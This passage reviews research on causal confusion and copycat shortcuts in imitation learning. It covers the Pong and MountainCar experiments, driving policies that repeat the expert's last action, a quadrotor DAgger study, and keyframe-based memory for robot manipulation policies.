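The fair comparison for the search is a policy that uses the same encoder but never sees the digit. The search recovered nearly all of the score lost to the digit in Pong and about half in Enduro. In UpNDown it outscored the policy without the digit, perhaps because a search guided by reward also switches off other inputs that hurt play. However, the encoder alone lowered the UpNDown score by a third, even without the digit.

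De Haan and colleagues also checked which inputs the search had discarded in Pong by replacing them with random values and redrawing the screen with the decoder. The digit showing the previous action changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

The dropout baseline is the network from step 2 with every input switched on and no search. It helped in MountainCar, Hopper and UpNDown, though less than the search did, but in Pong it scored lower than the policy with no remedy. One likely reason is that a network trained on random halves of 30 inputs almost never receives all 30 together during training.

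DAgger, which asks the expert about states the learner reaches, eventually removes the shortcut, but it needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. The expert-query version of the search improved on the confounded policy with about 20 queries in MountainCar and fewer than 150 in Hopper, but it closed only part of the gap. It did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is a poor proxy for reward. This is plausible in Pong, where the paddle's movements matter little while the ball is moving away and a great deal just before it arrives, but an average over queries weights both equally.

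In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network learns to distinguish the imitator's runs from the expert's, and the imitator learns by reinforcement to make its runs indistinguishable. GAIL evaluates the policy in situations that the policy's own actions produced, so copying the last action gives no advantage if it leads to behaviour unlike the expert's. Accordingly, GAIL learned Hopper equally well with and without the cue. It needed about 1,500 episodes to match the performance that the subset search reached in tens of episodes, and it never rose above chance on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues did not test it on MountainCar because standard versions of GAIL do not handle discrete actions.

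The search works best when the cue is a separate input that can be switched off. To test this, the experimenters applied a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, making each a mixture of position, speed and previous action. The rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes of search, and from −140 to −165 when 20 expert queries were used instead. MountainCar subtracts one point per step, so these policies took 8 and 25 steps longer to get out of the valley.

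*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) adds that de Haan and colleagues put the cue into simplified environments by hand, and that their search requires access to the environment. Policies also learn to copy the previous action from ordinary video history, which has no displayed digit to cover.

### The rival explanation: feedback and covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute the problem to covariate shift, a distribution shift in a model's inputs, and deny that it is causal. Feedback makes the shift worse because a wrong action becomes part of the next input and makes the same mistake more likely.

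Spencer and colleagues base their argument on the strict definition of a confounder, which is something that makes the relation between what the learner sees and what the expert does differ in the recordings from what a controlled experiment would find. De Haan and colleagues identify the previous state and action as the confounder, but Spencer and colleagues point out that the learner can observe both. When everything is observed and unlimited data cover every situation, behavioural cloning recovers the expert's policy. If it fails in practice, either there were too few data or the policy class could not represent the expert.

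Some of this is a dispute about words, since de Haan and colleagues also describe causal confusion as an effect of distribution shift. The larger disagreement is about when a learner needs more than recordings. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit every state the learner reaches? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
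| Easy | Yes | Not needed in their analysis | Enough demonstrations and good training |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert who answers queries |

In the Goldilocks regime, plain cloning has a performance gap of at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does, and T, u and ε mean the same as in the bounds for DAgger. With ε = 0.001, T = 100, u = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 0.5 mistakes per run, compared with 10 from T²ε. Spencer and colleagues propose lowering it by running the learner in a simulator, estimating the ratio for each recorded state, and weighting the training examples by that ratio. If the estimates are exact, the bound falls to Tuε, or 0.1 mistakes per run, with no new questions to the expert.

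This is a principled way to weight the examples where the clock is wrong. For the car with the brake light, frames that show a pedestrian ahead and the light off are rare in the recordings but common when the copying policy drives, so the method gives them more weight. But a car that fails to brake will soon be closer to the pedestrian with the light off than any recorded driver was. The method has no recorded frames like that to reweight, so the car is in the hard regime unless its policy can learn to represent the expert's.

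Spencer and colleagues report no results for their reweighting method because plain cloning left no room for improvement. On seven standard control tasks with 25 expert runs each, cloning mostly performed within the expert's margin of error. They also say that cloning gave reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks when they repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found it weak.

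Their most relevant test adds the previous action to the input. In MountainCar, the clone scored −105.4 with the previous action and −107.8 without it, while the expert scored −99.6. The clone was trained on about 2,500 recorded steps, well within the range that de Haan and colleagues used. Ordinary training could therefore find the intended policy in this task, and the earlier failure looks like a result of poor search or too little data. The evidence from other tasks is less clear. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, adding the previous action lowered the score from 5,349 to 4,451, but scores varied so much between runs that the drop may be chance.

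The reruns with the previous action do not include Hopper or any Atari game. Pong, where the displayed digit lowered the held-out loss but ruined the policy's play, therefore remains the better evidence for de Haan and colleagues' view. Settling the question would require training an imitation policy on Pong with far more data and for much longer, then checking whether the digit still lowers the held-out loss. If it does not, Pong is like MountainCar, and neither rewards nor an expert's answers are necessary.

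### Removing the cue without asking the expert

Several later methods try to avoid expert queries. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) also avoid rewards, by controlling how each demonstration starts. Later in a run, nearly all variables are correlated because they share a past. But if the experimenters draw the starting state at random, the "previous action" displayed at the first moment is unrelated to that state, because no earlier events link them.

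The method keeps an input if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that input and to the expert's actions over the next few steps, and masks it otherwise. With unlimited demonstrations and under certain assumptions, it provably never masks an input that the expert uses. One assumption is that the expert uses only information that comes from the system's true state.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the masked policy on balancing a pole on a cart, with a coloured square that showed the last action. It performed nearly as well as a policy whose designers had covered the square by hand. On a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target, the masked policy clearly beat plain cloning but did worse than a policy with the cue covered by hand. They attribute this gap to the encoder, which did not separate the cue cleanly from the rest of the image.

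*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem, in which the expert has information that the imitator never gets. For example, a driver who has heard the weather forecast slows down for ice that the camera can't show. An imitator with a memory may learn from the recordings that driving fast means there is no ice. That inference is sound when the driver chose the speed, but not when the imitator did. Spencer and colleagues agree that such a hidden cause would make cloning fail even with unlimited data.

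In a small example, one of five slot machines pays out with probability ¾ and the others with probability ¼. The expert knows which machine is good and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator lacks this information, so it picks its first machine at random, and loses. The loss should lower its estimate of the probability that this machine is the good one from 20% to about 8%. But an imitator that has learned from the expert's runs also treats its own choice as evidence, because the choices in those runs came from an expert who knew the good machine. Its estimate instead rises to 33%, and it tends to play the same machine again.

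Vuorio and colleagues let the imitator explore and train a model to infer the hidden variable from how the environment responds. The exploring policy has no access to that variable, so its actions don't mislead the model. The same model then infers the variable in the expert's recordings, and the cloned policy takes the inferred value as an extra input. In three simulated control tasks the method clearly beat plain cloning, and in two of them it matched DAgger without querying the expert, though it does require practice in the environment.

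In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the subset search to a robot policy that predicts action chunks. Their method, Causal-ACT, switches features of an ordinary image network on and off, without an encoder trained to separate them. They argue that separating the features is theoretically unnecessary because the function from the relevant features to the action is well defined even when the features influence each other. The search still requires a reward for each trial run.

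In the simulated task used to test Causal-ACT, one robot arm picks up a red cube and hands it to another arm. Six other cubes lay on the table in every demonstration. Removing these cubes cut the standard policy's success rate from 89% to 23%, while Causal-ACT's was 82%. Part of that gain came from training on random subsets of features, since the policy reached 48% with a randomly chosen subset and no search for a better one. With every feature switched on, its success rate was 2%, which fits the explanation above for dropout's poor result in Pong.

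The extra cubes were probably not a shortcut. They never moved or changed colour, so they could help predict the next action only as landmarks. The standard policy may instead have performed badly because the scene was unfamiliar. Training it on demonstrations with one to six extra cubes, each number equally likely, in varied positions and colours raised its success rate to 91%, more than the search achieved.

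Designers who know the cue can leave it out of the policy's input. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small module that corrects the actions of a larger robot model and learns from moments when a human operator takes over. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the robot model succeeded in 57.5% of attempts on its own, 40% with a correction module that received the model's proposed action as an input, and 95% with one that received only the size of the proposed movement.

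In this case, the cue is part of the training target. If the operator's action is h and the model's is b, the module has to learn h − b. A module that receives b can output f − b for any function f of its inputs, and adding b back leaves f. Guo and colleagues prove that training such a module is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, and that more data do not change this. A large network with plenty of recordings might still clone the operator well, but a small module with a handful of corrections has to relearn the whole task in the situations where the larger model failed.

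## Driving and flying policies that repeat the expert's last action

De Haan and colleagues had to draw the previous action on the Pong screen, but ordinary driving video already reveals it. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show how far the road markings have moved, and so how fast the car is going. A third shows whether it is speeding up or slowing down. A policy that receives these frames, or a speedometer reading, can infer whether the driver was just pressing the accelerator or brake and predict the same action again. Researchers call this the copycat problem. According to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, it arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the input.

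Driving easily meets the first condition. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how much the expert's action changes between frames in 100 hours of simulated driving. Each action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for the pedals. The squared change was below 0.001 in 68.8% of frames and reached 0.1 in only 9%.

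### Why repeating the last action scores well

Suppose a car has two actions, go and stop, and the driver switches between them in 2% of frames. On held-out recordings, a policy that repeats the driver's last action is right in 98% of frames. A policy that instead predicts the action from the scene (the lights, the pedestrians, the car in front) is right in only 97%, because some images are hard to interpret.

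A network can use both cues, but it has to follow one when they disagree. The figures below assume that hard images are no more common when the driver switches actions than at other times. In 1.94% of all frames (0.02 × 0.97), the driver has just switched and the scene reading is right. In 2.94% (0.98 × 0.03), the driver has repeated the last action and the scene reading is wrong. When the cues disagree, the last action is therefore right about three times for every two times the scene reading is. The policy with the highest accuracy on the recordings repeats the last action in every frame, even though it could read 97% of the scenes correctly.

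Predicting the driver's action from the scene is more accurate than repeating the last action only if the prediction is wrong less often than the driver changes action. Doubling the recording's frame rate halves the share of frames where the action changes, from 2% to 1%, so predictions from the scene then have to be right more than 99% of the time.

If the network could learn to read every scene, it would eventually stop copying the last action, but slowly. The correlation between one action and the next is 0.96 in this example (98% minus 2%), so the formula for the two-cue policy gives an escape time of 6.9/(1 − 0.96²), or about 88 units, compared with 7 without the last action as a cue. The same recordings can therefore produce a failure of search in one network and a favoured shortcut in another that reads images less well.

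When a policy that copies its last action drives a car, it gets stuck at red lights. While the car waits, its last action is stop. When the light turns green, the car should go, but the policy repeats the stop. The same conflict recurs in every following frame, so the car never moves. In a recording of a human driver, the conflict appears in only one frame per red light.

### Better predictions, worse driving

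Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, came across this effect while testing something else. They trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's own navigation system. Each policy received the view through the windscreen and an overhead sketch of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and chose among nine combinations of steering and speed. In some versions, the sketch also showed where the car had recently been.

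| Top of the sketch | Car's past positions | Held-out perplexity | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | hidden | 0.989 | 269 | 3.4 |
| Direction of travel | shown | 0.834 | 145 | 6.5 |
| North | hidden | 0.969 | 236 | 2.5 |
| North | shown | 0.853 | 97 | 6.6 |

Lower perplexity means a better fit. The figures are average negative log-likelihoods, so the drop from 0.989 to 0.834 means the typical probability assigned to the expert's action rose from about 37% to 43%. On the road, the same change nearly halved the distance between interventions and nearly doubled the collisions. Interventions occurred when the car was stuck or had stood still for 30 seconds, which is the expected failure for a policy that copies the last action.

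Wang and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting to the expert's data. Simple memorisation cannot explain it, because the fit also improved on held-out drives. De Haan and colleagues reinterpret the result as causal confusion and point to earlier driving studies in which history also made policies worse. Their interpretation is consistent with the results, but nobody changed the displayed track to see whether the policy followed it. Results also varied widely between runs. Adding a road map, which contains no information about the last action, to the sketch also reduced the distance, but only from 269 to 219.

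### The inertia problem

A policy that sees only a single frame can also repeat the expert's last action if it receives the car's speed. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, gave their network one camera image, a navigation command such as "turn left", and the speedometer reading. The speed is useful because a single image does not show whether the car needs to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed. But in the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays stationary in the next frame, so the network learned to associate low speed with no throttle, and cars that had stopped had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

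*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* counts an episode as an inertia failure if time ran out after the car had gone at least eight seconds without using the throttle. The share of such failures grew as training data increased from 2 to 100 hours, and most of the best driving scores came from policies trained on only 10 hours. The paper attributes this to the variety of the data growing more slowly than the amount. Ten times as many hours in the same simulated town contain ten times as many frames of waiting at lights, but few new reasons to set off.

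Their remedy keeps the speedometer input and also trains the network to predict the car's speed from the image alone. Both tasks share the layers that process the image, so those layers have to represent things that correlate with speed, such as free road ahead, bends and traffic lights. In the two-cue policy, this corresponds to training u, the weight that computes the intended feature, through a separate task. In an unfamiliar town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

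Codevilla and colleagues also trained two networks that differed only in their random seed. One drove into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no hazard and ran out of time. Since both networks were trained on the same data, the data alone cannot have determined how readily a policy stops.

### Hiding or erasing the past

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes a network that drove a real car. Some of its training examples hid the car's past motion so that the network couldn't always rely on it. It is hard to tell how much this helped, because the paper attributes most of the improvement to synthetic near-accidents and to extra penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

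Later tests of the idea gave mixed results. Chuang and colleagues hid past frames with 50% probability in the driving simulator CARLA and found almost no benefit. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* reports that the method scored lower than plain cloning in five of six simulated robot tasks. But in *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024), which models whole streets of traffic, the same 50% dropout improved every closed-loop measure. With full histories, the simulated cars accelerated or braked too much.

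The difference probably arises because the traffic model never receives a history after training, so it always uses the behaviour it learned from examples without one. A network that gets its history back after training can keep copying the last action. Removing the history permanently also loses less information in traffic simulation, where the current state can include every vehicle's velocity, than it does for a policy whose only input is a single image.

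*Fighting Copycat Agents* keeps the history and erases only the previous action from the features computed from it. The paper first checks that cloned policies do copy past actions. In six simulated robot tasks, the policies saw joint positions in the last two frames but no velocities. A small network then predicted each action from the nine before it. Its error was lower on the clones' actions than on the expert's in every task, by a factor of 8 for Hopper and 38 for a humanoid. Clones whose actions had become more predictable also tended to earn less of the expert's reward. Some policies cloned from a running robot never left the resting position.

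The remedy trains three networks together. An encoder turns the frames into features e, a decoder F predicts the expert's action aₜ from e, and an adversary D tries to recover the previous action aₜ₋₁. The encoder and decoder minimise the following quantity, while the adversary maximises it:

ℓ(F(e), aₜ) + λK(e) − αℓ(D(e, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

K(e) penalises any information in the features, and λ and α set the strength of the two extra terms. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's objective improves when the adversary performs worse.

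The adversary also receives the current action aₜ. Consecutive actions are so similar that removing all information about the previous one would also remove the information needed to predict the current one. Because the adversary has aₜ, hiding what the two actions share doesn't make the previous action harder to predict, so the encoder removes only the information specific to the previous action.

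The full method raised the reward from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper (the expert scored 1,780) and from 592 to 1,296 in Walker2d (the expert scored 2,428). De Haan and colleagues' subset search did worse than plain cloning in all four tasks where it could run, probably because its encoder did not separate the previous action from the other inputs.

In Hopper, with the adversary alone and no penalty K, the reward rose from 293 to 683, while the error in predicting the expert's next action on test data rose from 0.00089 to 0.00948. The better policy had more than ten times the prediction error, so this was a failure in which the loss favoured copying the last action.

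The method has not carried over well to camera images. Its inventors found no significant improvement there, and it did slightly worse than plain behavioral cloning in Chuang and colleagues' driving tests.

### Making the right answer easier to learn

Keyframe weighting, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives more weight to training frames in which the expert's action changes unexpectedly. In the go-or-stop example, weighting the switches ten times more heavily raises their share of the training loss from 2% to 17%. Copying the last action is then right only 83% of the time on the weighted data, so a policy that interprets 97% of scenes correctly fits better. The weighting can therefore make training favour using the scene over copying, provided that the network can interpret the scenes in which the driver switches.

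In 2022, Wen and colleagues proposed priming, in which one network makes a rough guess at the action from the latest frame alone, and a second network receives this guess along with the full history. The second network can use this scene-based guess by learning a single weight, so priming should help most when a policy would otherwise be slow to stop copying the last action. But if the rough guess is right in 97% of frames and the last action is right in 98%, copying still fits the recordings better.

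Chuang and colleagues use two networks. The memory network takes the current frame and six earlier ones and is trained to predict the change in action, r = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. The policy network takes the current frame and the memory network's internal features, m, and predicts the action. Gradients from the policy network do not reach the memory network, so training the policy cannot turn those features into a record of the last action.

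They justify this choice of target with an inequality:

I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(r | aₜ₋₁) − H(r | m)

The left side is the information the memory m gives about the next action beyond what the previous action gives. H stands for uncertainty. The data fix the first term on the right, so training can raise the bound only by reducing the second, which is the uncertainty about the change in action once m is known. The memory should therefore predict the change well. For a car waiting at a light, this target is zero until the car sets off, so knowing the last action helps little on its own. Chuang and colleagues note that training this way is not guaranteed to remove all information about the last action.

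The table compares most of these methods in CARLA, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather. None of the policies received the car's speed. The scores are successful runs out of 100 in the training town, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic | Stops when the past is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest frame only | 37.6 | 13.1 | – |
| Seven frames, plain cloning | 67.1 | 34.1 | 40.9% |
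| Adversary | 58.0 | 31.2 | – |
| History dropout | 70.1 | 35.6 | – |
| Keyframe weighting | 74.4 | 41.9 | 23.0% |
| DAgger, 150,000 expert labels | 69.7 | 42.7 | – |
| Predicting the change in action | 78.1 | 52.0 | 16.2% |

The last column comes from a crossed test. Chuang and colleagues took recorded frames in which the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep going, then replaced all the earlier frames with copies of the current one. This made the car appear to be standing still, although the scene gave no reason to stop. The policy trained with plain cloning switched to stopping in 40.9% of cases.

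Seeing past frames improved driving in these tests but worsened it in Grand Theft Auto. In CARLA, a policy given a single image and no speedometer reading can't tell how it or anyone else is moving, and lacking this information harms its driving more than copying the expert's last action does. Even so, many of the failures with seven frames were cars that stopped for an obstacle and never restarted.

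The winning method performs well, but the explanation of why it works is less convincing. When Chuang and colleagues trained the memory network to predict the previous action, which should have made copying easy, the policy still completed 47.0 runs in dense traffic, 12.9 more than plain cloning. When they trained it to predict the current action, the policy completed 41.3. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from splitting the network in two, and a smaller part from the choice of target.

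These comparisons used a 2019 driving network that other systems had outperformed by 2022. Research on causal confusion has continued since then. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human demonstrators' recorded gaze to guide training towards the relevant parts of the image. Like the adversary, it adds knowledge that the recorded actions do not contain.

### A drone that followed its last command

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) gives the most detailed recent diagnosis of copying. Lee trained a policy to fly a simulated quadrotor through forests, past three to six waypoints set 10 to 40 metres apart. The expert, a planner given the position of every tree, supplied about 5.5 million frames. The policy received a colour and depth image, the direction and distance of the next waypoint, and 13 numbers describing the drone's own state, including its measured velocity and the last command sent to the flight controller.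 It output a chunk of 16 velocity commands covering the next 0.32 seconds.

On held-out expert flights, the first command in the chunk was typically within 0.02 m/s of the expert's. In closed loop, the policy completed none of 60 missions. It crashed in 52% of them and ran out of time in the rest.

To find out which inputs the policy used, Lee took 5,000 expert frames and replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. The expert's commands in two such frames typically differed by 1.13 m/s. Swapping the last command changed the policy's output by 0.85 m/s and brought it within 0.31 m/s of the expert's command for the other frame. Swapping the image or the waypoint changed the output by only 0.01 m/s, so the policy was hardly responding to the trees or the destination.

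Each expert command was also within about 0.02 m/s of the one before, so copying the last command fitted the recordings almost perfectly. The policy made a new decision about 30 times a second, so errors of 0.02 m/s in the same direction would make the command drift by 0.6 m/s every second, and nothing in the image or the waypoint would correct it.

To prevent copying of the last command, Lee trained another policy with that input fixed at its average value. This policy copied the measured velocity instead. Replacing that velocity with the one from another frame changed the policy's output by 1.17 m/s and brought it within 0.21 m/s of the other frame's command. The policy's error on expert frames was still only 0.04 m/s, but it also failed all 60 of its missions.

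Lee then used DAgger. In each round, a policy flew 201 missions while the planner labelled every state with the correct command and took over when a crash threatened. The policy from the first round was the first to succeed, completing 38 of 180 test missions without help. It succeeded in 12 of the 60 missions that the plain clone had also flown. Further rounds did not improve the results, even with remedies borrowed from work on driving.

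| Training | Last command swapped | Velocity swapped | Image swapped | Error on expert frames | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 of 60 |
| Cloning, no last command | – | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 of 60 |
| One DAgger round | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 | – | 38 of 180 |
| Two rounds | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.02 | – | 23 of 180 |
| Three rounds, no last command | – | 1.10 | – | – | 20 of 180 |
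| Three rounds, no last command or velocity | – | – | 0.43 | 0.31 | 24 of 180 |
| Three rounds, both hidden in half the frames | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 28 of 180 |
| Three rounds, keyframe weighting | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 28 of 180 |

The swap and error columns give medians in m/s, measured on expert frames. On those frames, the policies trained with DAgger copied as much as the plain clone did. In states that the first-round policy reached by itself, swapping the image changed its output by a median of 0.17 m/s, and by at least 1.41 m/s in a tenth of frames. This policy had learned to use the camera in some situations but still copied on expert flights, where copying works. Its median error in its own states was 0.49 m/s, hardly better than the plain clone's 0.50 m/s in the same states, so the reason for its successes remains unclear.

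The success rate rose from 74% to 94% over the three DAgger rounds, but it would have been a misleading measure of the policy because the planner was flying between a third and half of the time.

Only the policy that received neither the last command nor the velocity stopped copying. Its error on expert frames was 0.31 m/s, roughly ten times that of the others, so for this network and these inputs, policies that used the shortcut matched the expert more closely than the one that didn't. Some of this gap comes from missing information. The expert flew each training mission with a speed limit of 3, 5 or 7 m/s, drawn at random, and the policy never received the limit. It can often be inferred from the drone's current velocity, but not from an image and a waypoint. Lee had also trained the image encoder beforehand and frozen it, so errors in flight could not improve how it represented trees.

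Missing information may also explain the plateau in DAgger. The camera covers only 73 degrees. On the expert's own flights, its command pointed outside the camera's view, or to where the depth reading was invalid, in 3.7% of frames. In the states that the first-round policy reached, this happened in 34% of frames. The expert could still give the right command because it knew where the trees were, but the policy often had no image from which to learn that command. Lee trained each version only once, so small differences between the later versions are weak evidence that one is better than another.

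A safety filter raised success the most, without changing the policy. It kept obstacles in memory for 15 seconds, blocked commands that led towards them, and nudged the drone towards its waypoint after a stall, so that a policy copying a hover command would not hover forever. With the filter, the first-round policy completed 94 of the 180 missions. The other five DAgger policies improved by about as much, including the one that had stopped copying.

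## Robot policies given a long history

Suppose a robot has to put exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button. The current image doesn't show whether the robot has added both handfuls, because the bowl may have contained marshmallows at the start. Hiding the history can stop a driving policy from repeating the expert's last action, but this robot needs the history to do its task. The remedy therefore has to change what the policy learns from the history.

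### Tasks that need a memory

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, built three simulated tasks that a robot cannot solve from the current view:

- **Ingredient-Insertion:** The robot puts two lemons into a bowl and presses a button. A lemon becomes invisible when it touches the bowl. The table starts with 6 to 10 lemons, so counting the remaining ones does not help.
- **Fixed-Password:** The robot enters 1112134 on nine buttons, whose order changes in every run. After a 1, the next digit may be 1, 2 or 3, so remembering only the last press is not enough.
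- **Variable-Password:** The robot receives a four-digit password with at least one repeated digit and enters it on three buttons.

The researchers collected 600 to 900 human demonstrations per task and trained three versions of a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a chunk of actions. The memoryless version received only the current observation. The history version also received four or five earlier frames, spread evenly over the last 4 to 13 seconds. The oracle received the current observation and the true state, such as the number of buttons pressed so far, so its score shows what the robot could do with a perfect memory.

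The history version scored well below the oracle, but it did not collapse as earlier work had suggested it would. It entered 55.5% of the digits correctly on Fixed-Password. This measure is generous, since pressing 1 seven times would score 57%, so the score alone doesn't show whether the policy was keeping count.

### Predicting longer chunks

Sobol Mark and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the number of buttons pressed from the policy's internal features. They compared policies that predicted the next 10 actions with policies that predicted the next 50. The classifier was accurate for both on new expert runs. On the policies' own runs, its error was 7.2 times as high for the 10-action policies, where its accuracy was close to chance, and 2.9 times as high for the 50-action policies.

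Shortening the chunks also sharply lowered the history version's success but hardly affected the oracle's. One likely reason is that an arm's next few actions mostly continue its current movement, so the policy can predict them by extending its recent motion. A longer chunk is more likely to include the start of the next press, which depends on the count. A policy trained on chunks of 50 that carried out only 10 actions before predicting again still did much better than one trained on chunks of 10. Much of the benefit therefore came from what the policy learned in training rather than from carrying out more actions between predictions.

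Chunks also help policies without history. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. Policies that chose one action at a time from the current image succeeded in 68.9% of runs, and policies that used chunks succeeded in 89.2%. But a delayed policy, which chose one action at a time from an image several steps old, succeeded in 94.0%.

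An old image can be more useful than a new one because the operators paused during the task, holding the arm still at the handle for a moment before pulling a drawer open. The image barely changes during the pause, so a policy given only the current image cannot determine how long it has waited. An older image may still show the arm approaching, which the policy can use to time the pull. Older images also come from earlier in the run, when the robot has had less time to drift off course.

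Delay does not fully explain the advantage of chunks. When the task was to hang a tool on a stand, chunks succeeded 75.2% of the time and the best fixed delay only 51.6%. Choosing a random delay at each step raised the success rate to 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues compare the effect to that of an ensemble, in which several different predictors together make fewer errors than one.

They also note that policies given the full history usually do much worse than delayed policies. They suspect this is because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the history, so a few dozen demonstrations cover very few of them.

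### Training the network to report the true state

If the history version fails because its network does not compute the count, training it to compute the count should help. In the Fixed-Password training, Sobol Mark and colleagues also trained the image encoder to output how many buttons the robot had pressed so far.

The extra target made the reported count more accurate on new expert runs. On the policy's own runs, however, the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven possible counts. The policy's score fell from 56% to 19%. A policy that had only lost count, and pressed digits at random in the proportions of the password, would score about 39%, so the extra training probably did other damage too, such as making the count consistently wrong or the movements worse.

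A rule can give the correct count on every expert run without detecting any presses. For example, when a skilled operator's arm dips towards a button and rises again, it has almost always pressed the button, so counting dips works as well as counting presses. The robot sometimes dips and misses, and then counting dips gives the wrong number. Adding the count as an extra training target can't teach the network to count presses rather than dips, because the two coincide throughout the training data. Sobol Mark and colleagues did not establish which cue their network used, so the dips are only an illustration.

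They conclude that the bottleneck is coverage, the share of the histories a robot may encounter that also appear in its training data. If each frame can show any of ten situations, a policy that sees one frame has ten possible inputs to learn, while a policy that sees five has 100,000. Skilled operators produce only a small fraction of these histories because they rarely miss, hesitate or try again. A robot that makes mistakes produces many of the others.

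The result is good evidence that better features on expert runs need not carry over to the robot's own runs. It is weaker evidence that coverage is the only limiting factor, because it comes from one extra target on one task. Other changes to training made a large difference with the same demonstrations. Longer chunks helped, and freezing an image encoder that had learned from single frames lowered the Fixed-Password score from 55.5% to 43.5%. A more direct test would be to label the true count on the policy's own runs and train on those labels too, as DAgger does with actions. If accuracy then recovered, missing histories would be the likely cause.

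### Keeping only the important moments

Sobol Mark and colleagues' remedy, Big Picture Policies (BPP), reduces the number of different histories the policy must learn to handle. It gives the policy only the current observation and a few keyframes, which are images of moments that matter to the task, such as the robot picking up a mug. The policy therefore receives nearly the same input from runs that differ only in missed grasps or pauses.

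1. A designer writes a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether the hand has just picked up a mug.
2. Once a second, a vision-language model answers the question from the current wrist-camera image and the previous one.
3. When the answer changes from no to yes, the system stores that frame. A run of yes answers therefore produces only one keyframe.
4. The policy chooses its actions from the current observation and the stored frames.

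The model, Gemini 3 Pro, takes 3 to 5 seconds to answer, so during training the system withholds each keyframe for three seconds. This teaches the policy to act before the newest keyframe arrives.

BPP outperformed every non-oracle method in all three simulated tasks, and in Variable-Password it also outperformed the oracle. Sobol Mark and colleagues then tested it on a real two-armed robot. Besides the marshmallow task, the robot had to search six drawers for keys, swap the mug in a coffee machine for a second mug, and take apart a stack of three coloured pieces and rebuild it in the original order. The table also includes past-token prediction, a rival method that trains a policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones.

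| Task | Current view only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer search | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Mug replacement | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Stacking puzzle (share completed) | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

The headline improvement of 70% is relative, a rise from 31.8% to 53.6%. The samples are also small. In the drawer search, keyframes succeeded in 6 of 18 runs and the memoryless policy in 2. On the stacking puzzle, keyframes and past-token prediction each completed the whole task only twice in 18 runs.

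The memoryless policy failed by opening and closing the same drawer repeatedly, or by pressing the button after one handful of marshmallows. The policy with plain history sometimes carried an empty gripper to the bowl and made the dropping motion anyway, and sometimes went back for another grasp after a successful one. It seemed to replay the demonstrations regardless of what the camera showed. The marshmallow demonstrations included a few failed grasps and retries, but these were not enough to prevent this behavior.

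Keyframes also have weaknesses. The vision-language model sometimes labeled an empty-handed drop as successful, so the robot pressed the button too early. In some mug runs, the robot had to make its next decision before the keyframe arrived.

*Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar keyframe policy on four memory tasks, three of them simulated. The policy succeeded in 66.8% of runs on average. In two of the simulated tasks, every failure was due to control rather than memory. For example, the robot chose the right drawer but froze while opening it.

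The policy may have become used to keyframes arriving at particular times. Shifting those times slightly at random during training improved success considerably, while large shifts made it worse. So keyframes reduce the number of histories to cover, but the policy can still encounter timings it never saw in training.

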